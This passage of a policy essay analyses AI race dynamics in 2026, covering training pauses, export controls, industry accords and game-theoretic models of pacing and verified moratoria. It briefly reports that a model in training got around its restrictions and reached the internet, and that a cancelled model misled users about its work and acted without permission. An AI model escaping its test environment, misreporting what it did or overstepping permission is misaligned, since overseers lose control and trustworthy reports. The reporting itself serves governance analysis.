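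OpenAI's next pause was broader. On September 20, a model in training got around its restrictions and reached the internet, and the company suspended training of its most capable models. It used AI agents to search for other ways out of its test environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company decided to keep the models off the internet during training until it had better safeguards.

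OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September it cancelled the model's October release after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). The model misled users about what it had done more often than its predecessor did, and it sometimes started work without permission. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that OpenAI planned to reuse the underlying model for further training, so it did not have to start again.

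Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than they would have for an October release.

#### Whether rivals slowed, matched or overtook

Anthropic kept releasing models. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 in September and, by November, GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2. Neither Business Standard nor Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) mentions a competitor that slowed down because OpenAI had.

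OpenAI also stayed near the front despite the pauses. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5% above Claude Fable 5.2 at a twentieth of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It also beat the Anthropic model on a 3D design test. These comparisons accompanied OpenAI's own launch, so they show that OpenAI was competitive on some important tasks, but not that it led overall.

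None of this tests the race models well. The two OpenAI training pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, both shorter than the smallest recent lead on Epoch's index, 23 days, so the company could stop without giving a rival time to catch up. Both companies were also repairing their own security at the time, so any slowdown at one might have had nothing to do with the other. A model released in November depends on work that may have begun long before the September pause. Gan's model predicts that even if a competitor cut its research share to 10% for the whole race, rivals would finish only half a month later, a delay too small to detect in release dates.

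The October restart illustrates the problem of hidden progress. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but didn't announce it until about three weeks later. A rival that had slowed down out of solidarity would have spent those weeks holding back while OpenAI trained at full speed. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would have an incentive to exploit this kind of delay.

Commercial pressure remained strong. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both said it would make sense to pace AI development, yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while seeking new funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. InfoCity reports that it is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for self-improvement, the company's measure of how much a model can speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI had lost a few weeks adding safeguards, but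 the model it then released could help it develop AI faster. These events give a careful project no good reason to add months to its estimate of T.

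## Finding extra time when the lead is too short

If a rival needs 18 months to reach dangerous capability, most of the earlier cases require a lead of 7.5 to 12 months. A leading American company has at most about three months over its closest competitor. Rivals are unlikely to slow down voluntarily, so to gain the extra time the careful project would have to slow them, merge with them, or bind them to a common limit.

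### Secrecy, and the case for publishing

MIRI's plan always included secrecy. Gan estimates how much secrecy helps against a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its early progress from the leader's ideas. Halving the rate at which ideas spread increases the time this follower needs to catch up from 12 months to 14.9. If the leader pauses for as long as it safely can and spends that time on safety research, the risk of a catastrophe anywhere falls from 29% to 18%.

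Keeping ideas secret gains much less time against the leading companies, which can make their own discoveries. Theft is a danger with any rival, because a stolen model closes the whole gap at once. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is replacing outside software with its own.

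A conclusion in Gan's paper on racing companies seems to favour the opposite policy. If every company immediately published each finding about capabilities, all of them would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and win the commercial prize. Each company's research would also advance everyone else's systems, so the company would bear all the danger it added instead of a third. With both reasons to race gone, the companies would slow to the 69-month pace they would keep under a common rule.

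Secrecy preserves a lead for a developer that intends to use it, while full publication eliminates every lead and slows the race enough that a lead matters less. Gan acknowledges that real publication falls short of this ideal, because companies publish late, keep some research private, and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they do publish. A careful company that published alone would give away its lead without removing anyone else's reason to race.

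### One national project

Merging the leading American developers into one government-backed project would probably add more to the lead than secrecy would. The project would have no domestic competitor to outrun, so its nearest rivals would be Chinese developers, who are on average seven months behind. The act that needs half the capability range requires a slightly longer lead of 7.5 months.

However, the leader could not slow down as much as it might like. If three American companies all followed the common rule that suits them best, they would spend only 0.06% of their computing power on making models more capable. When Gan adds a foreign follower to the model, the follower overtakes them after about 13.6 months. The table shows what happens if the leader chooses a higher research share while the follower keeps racing.

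| Leader's share of computing power for capability research | Share for safety research | Global risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85%, the least that keeps the lead to the end | 5% | 72% |
| 2.5%, the best constant share | 5% | 57% |
| 5% | 25% | 41% |

In the middle row, the follower's system accounts for 33 of the 57 percentage points. A merger therefore lets the leader be more careful, but the pivotal act would still have to remove a large danger from abroad.

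A merger also takes time to negotiate and carry out, while foreign developers keep working. Once the companies have merged, a spy has only one organisation to penetrate, and no domestic competitor remains to correct a bad decision by its leaders. A foreign government might see a state AGI project as a weapons programme and speed up its own. The US government had not chosen this route by early December 2026. Its main agreement with the industry leaves the companies separate.

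### Denying chips to followers

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in November it extended the restrictions to companies that rent the chips abroad. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts that amount at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. Suppliers and data centres have 90 days to adapt.

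Such controls work even on a follower that borrows no ideas, but Gan's model suggests they gain little time. Cutting the follower's own research speed by 25% adds 1.5 months to the 12-month catch-up time. Research speed in the model rises only with the square root of computing power, so that cut requires removing about 44% of the follower's chips. Halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months.

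Some restricted chips also get past the controls. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions claims of black-market sales, and reports that restricted Nvidia chips recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. Even perfect controls would not slow an American competitor a few weeks behind. The controls may also make an agreement harder to reach, since China's Foreign Ministry said the November rule violated understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures".

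### Proposals for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because the world lacked those tools and each company was under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

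Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked growth in capabilities, with limited exemptions from antitrust law if necessary.
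3. Governments seek global coordination, particularly with China, and guard against secret violations.

He preferred checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer would need evidence that it had specific safety properties before advancing its capabilities further.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) reports Amodei's hope that slower progress could allow an extra year or two for alignment work and testing. That would more than cover the four to nine months the plan lacks. Whether it would be enough for safety depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model is 57 times too dangerous to meet a monthly risk limit of about 1%. At the assumed rate of progress, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would need 17.2 months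 to meet the limit. If the research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no schedule with a year's delay could meet it.

A year's delay would set back progress less than it seems to, because computing power keeps growing. With computing power doubling every six months, a developer that started a year late could follow the original research schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety.

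A rule that binds only American companies may backfire. In Gan's model, a limit on monthly risk cuts the danger from the leader's system from 75% to 65%. But if a foreign follower keeps racing, the global risk rises from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader most near the end, so the follower can catch up when both have their most dangerous systems.

#### The White House Accord

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of several leading companies endorsed a slower pace on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition were obstacles to slowing down.

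OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that on December 3 the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027.

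Gan notes that the Accord sets no limit on speed and no penalties, so each company gains as much as before from going faster. In his model, the risk would still fall from 75% to 54% if each company had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety but could otherwise race, and to 4% if the companies also had to keep a common pace. The Accord may make a rival's system less dangerous, but it doesn't give the careful project more time before that system arrives.

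#### A six-week delay and a dialogue

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News reports that smaller internal research continues and that Anthropic will extend the delay if its security work has not progressed enough. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments before each new training run and to let a regulator ban the release of models that are too dangerous. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become. If adopted, their proposal would turn a capability limit into a common rule.

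In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing toward superintelligence itself. He also thinks the safety standards it wants others to copy are badly inadequate.

Two agreements between the United States and China cover AI, but neither limits how fast anyone may develop it. In September the two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and that Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

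### Why a state might choose to stop

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, only if governments think a catastrophe would do little enough harm. Many critics of a moratorium assume that racing is better regardless. In the paper's model, two states each choose to pause, with maximum safety, or to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Loss of control harms both states, and that harm can exceed the value of winning.

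Their model has four possible outcomes, depending on that cost, the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence:

- Both states pause because a catastrophe would cost too much.
- Both race because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- Both would rather pause together than race, but each races if it expects the other to.
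- The leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it.

A simplified calculation shows how the third outcome arises. Suppose two equal states compete for a prize worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, worth 0.5. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 15% chance of happening and causes a loss of C. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which is less than 0.5 if C is above about 2.3. A government that considers a catastrophe three times as bad as winning is good should pause if it trusts its rival to pause, but race if it expects its rival to race.

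Roussel and colleagues therefore show that a moratorium can be in a state's interest, but in cases like this one it still needs trust or inspection. They find that racing is most likely when the states are nearly level. They also treat the choice as a single decision between full safety and a fixed risk, so in their model a state cannot join a pause and cheat later.

Their claim that a moratorium is becoming more plausible rests partly on public concern and expert warnings. In a 2023 YouGov poll, for example, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But the model depends on what governments believe, and in November 2026 Trump called AI "almost completely good".

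### Plan A and the agreement clock

The AI Futures Project has outlined a possible verified agreement, called Plan A. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers may train models only in audited clusters, and they make their research transparent.

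Such an agreement has to discourage secret violations. Gan models a pause in which both countries stop capability research, continue safety research and keep buying chips. If one country cheats, it gains the advantage unless the other finds out in time and restarts its own programme, in which case the race resumes.

The example gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for successful cheating, 1.0 for an open race, and 0.6 for waiting while the other country advances. If p is the chance of detection in time, cheating does not pay when

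p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This requires p, the chance of detecting a violation in time, to be at least 32%. If monitoring detects a violation at an average rate of m times a month and the other country has w months to respond, then p = 1 − e^(−mw). The minimum rate is m = 0.383/w, so halving the response time doubles the rate needed.

Each country loses 27m from monitoring and gains 1.5 from cooperating, so monitoring is worthwhile only if m is at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. This means the response time must be at least 6.9 months. A cheating follower's catch-up time starts at 12 months and shrinks as both countries add chips. After 18.9 months, it has fallen to 6.9 months, and the gain from cooperation no longer justifies the loss from monitoring.

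| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| The other country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Inspectors also verify equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower borrows half as much and does more of its own research | 2.5 |
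| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never begins |

Cheaper monitoring helps most when the countries are closely matched. Halving its cost makes an agreement possible even with a follower that has as much computing power as the leader and is six months behind.

The 31.8-month figure partly reflects the example's 36-month pause. After 31.8 months, the pause would end before a cheater could catch up, so Gan's calculation no longer applies. For a five-year pause like Plan A's, the same equations imply that cooperation could last about three years at half the monitoring cost. Plan A might do worse, because it pauses with much more capable AI, which would speed up a cheater's research.

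The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose without evidence. With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Mutual racing also remains a stable outcome, so the model shows that cooperation is possible, but not that governments would choose it.

If Gan uses his scenario's own estimate of the danger, a 75% risk at full speed, a different weakness is that the leader's threat to restart the race isn't credible at first. Racing would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation, and its rival would know this. The threat becomes credible only once safety research has made racing less deadly. With this estimate, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

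### What an agreement does to the plan

A pause much shorter than Plan A's could give the careful project the months it lacks. In the earlier example, the act needs half the capability range, 7.5 months of safety work and three months to carry out. If the project did all the safety work while everyone was paused, it would lose none of its lead to that work. By Gan's equations, the required lead would fall from 7.5 months to less than one. For an act at the full dangerous level, a nine-month pause would cut the required lead from 12 months to three, which a leading company might have.

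This arithmetic assumes that the project can do its safety work before its system reaches the capability it will use, that everyone knows when the pause will end, and that rivals resume no further ahead than where they stopped. Neither six weeks at one company nor an agreement on audits meets those conditions.

A longer agreement makes the act unnecessary only while it lasts, because states are then preventing a catastrophic AI themselves, or if the world learns to build safe systems in the meantime. In Gan's results, a two-year mutual pause lowers the risk to 7% if the first country to finish ends the danger for everyone, "for example through a defensive intervention", but the risk is 79% if the other country's development continues to the end. Such a defensive intervention is a pivotal act, or something close to one.

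MIRI became less hopeful about a technical solution, and since 2023 it has put an international halt ahead of technical plans. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their demand is stricter than Plan A, which lets development continue until AI matches top human experts.

MIRI's doubt concerns τ in the test. If nobody knows how to align even a minimal AGI, the safety work has no predictable end, and a lead of one or two years would not be enough. MIRI may have changed its priorities without being optimistic about governments, because a halt can be worth pursuing despite poor odds if the technical plan's odds are worse. In 2022 Yudkowsky doubted that governments could ban even gain-of-function research.

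A developer could support an agreement while preparing an act in case the agreement fails. But inspectors with full access would probably discover the preparations, and the other country would have good reason to treat them as the secret violation the agreement was meant to prevent. The developer would therefore have to disclose the act in advance, and governments would then decide whether anyone could carry it out.
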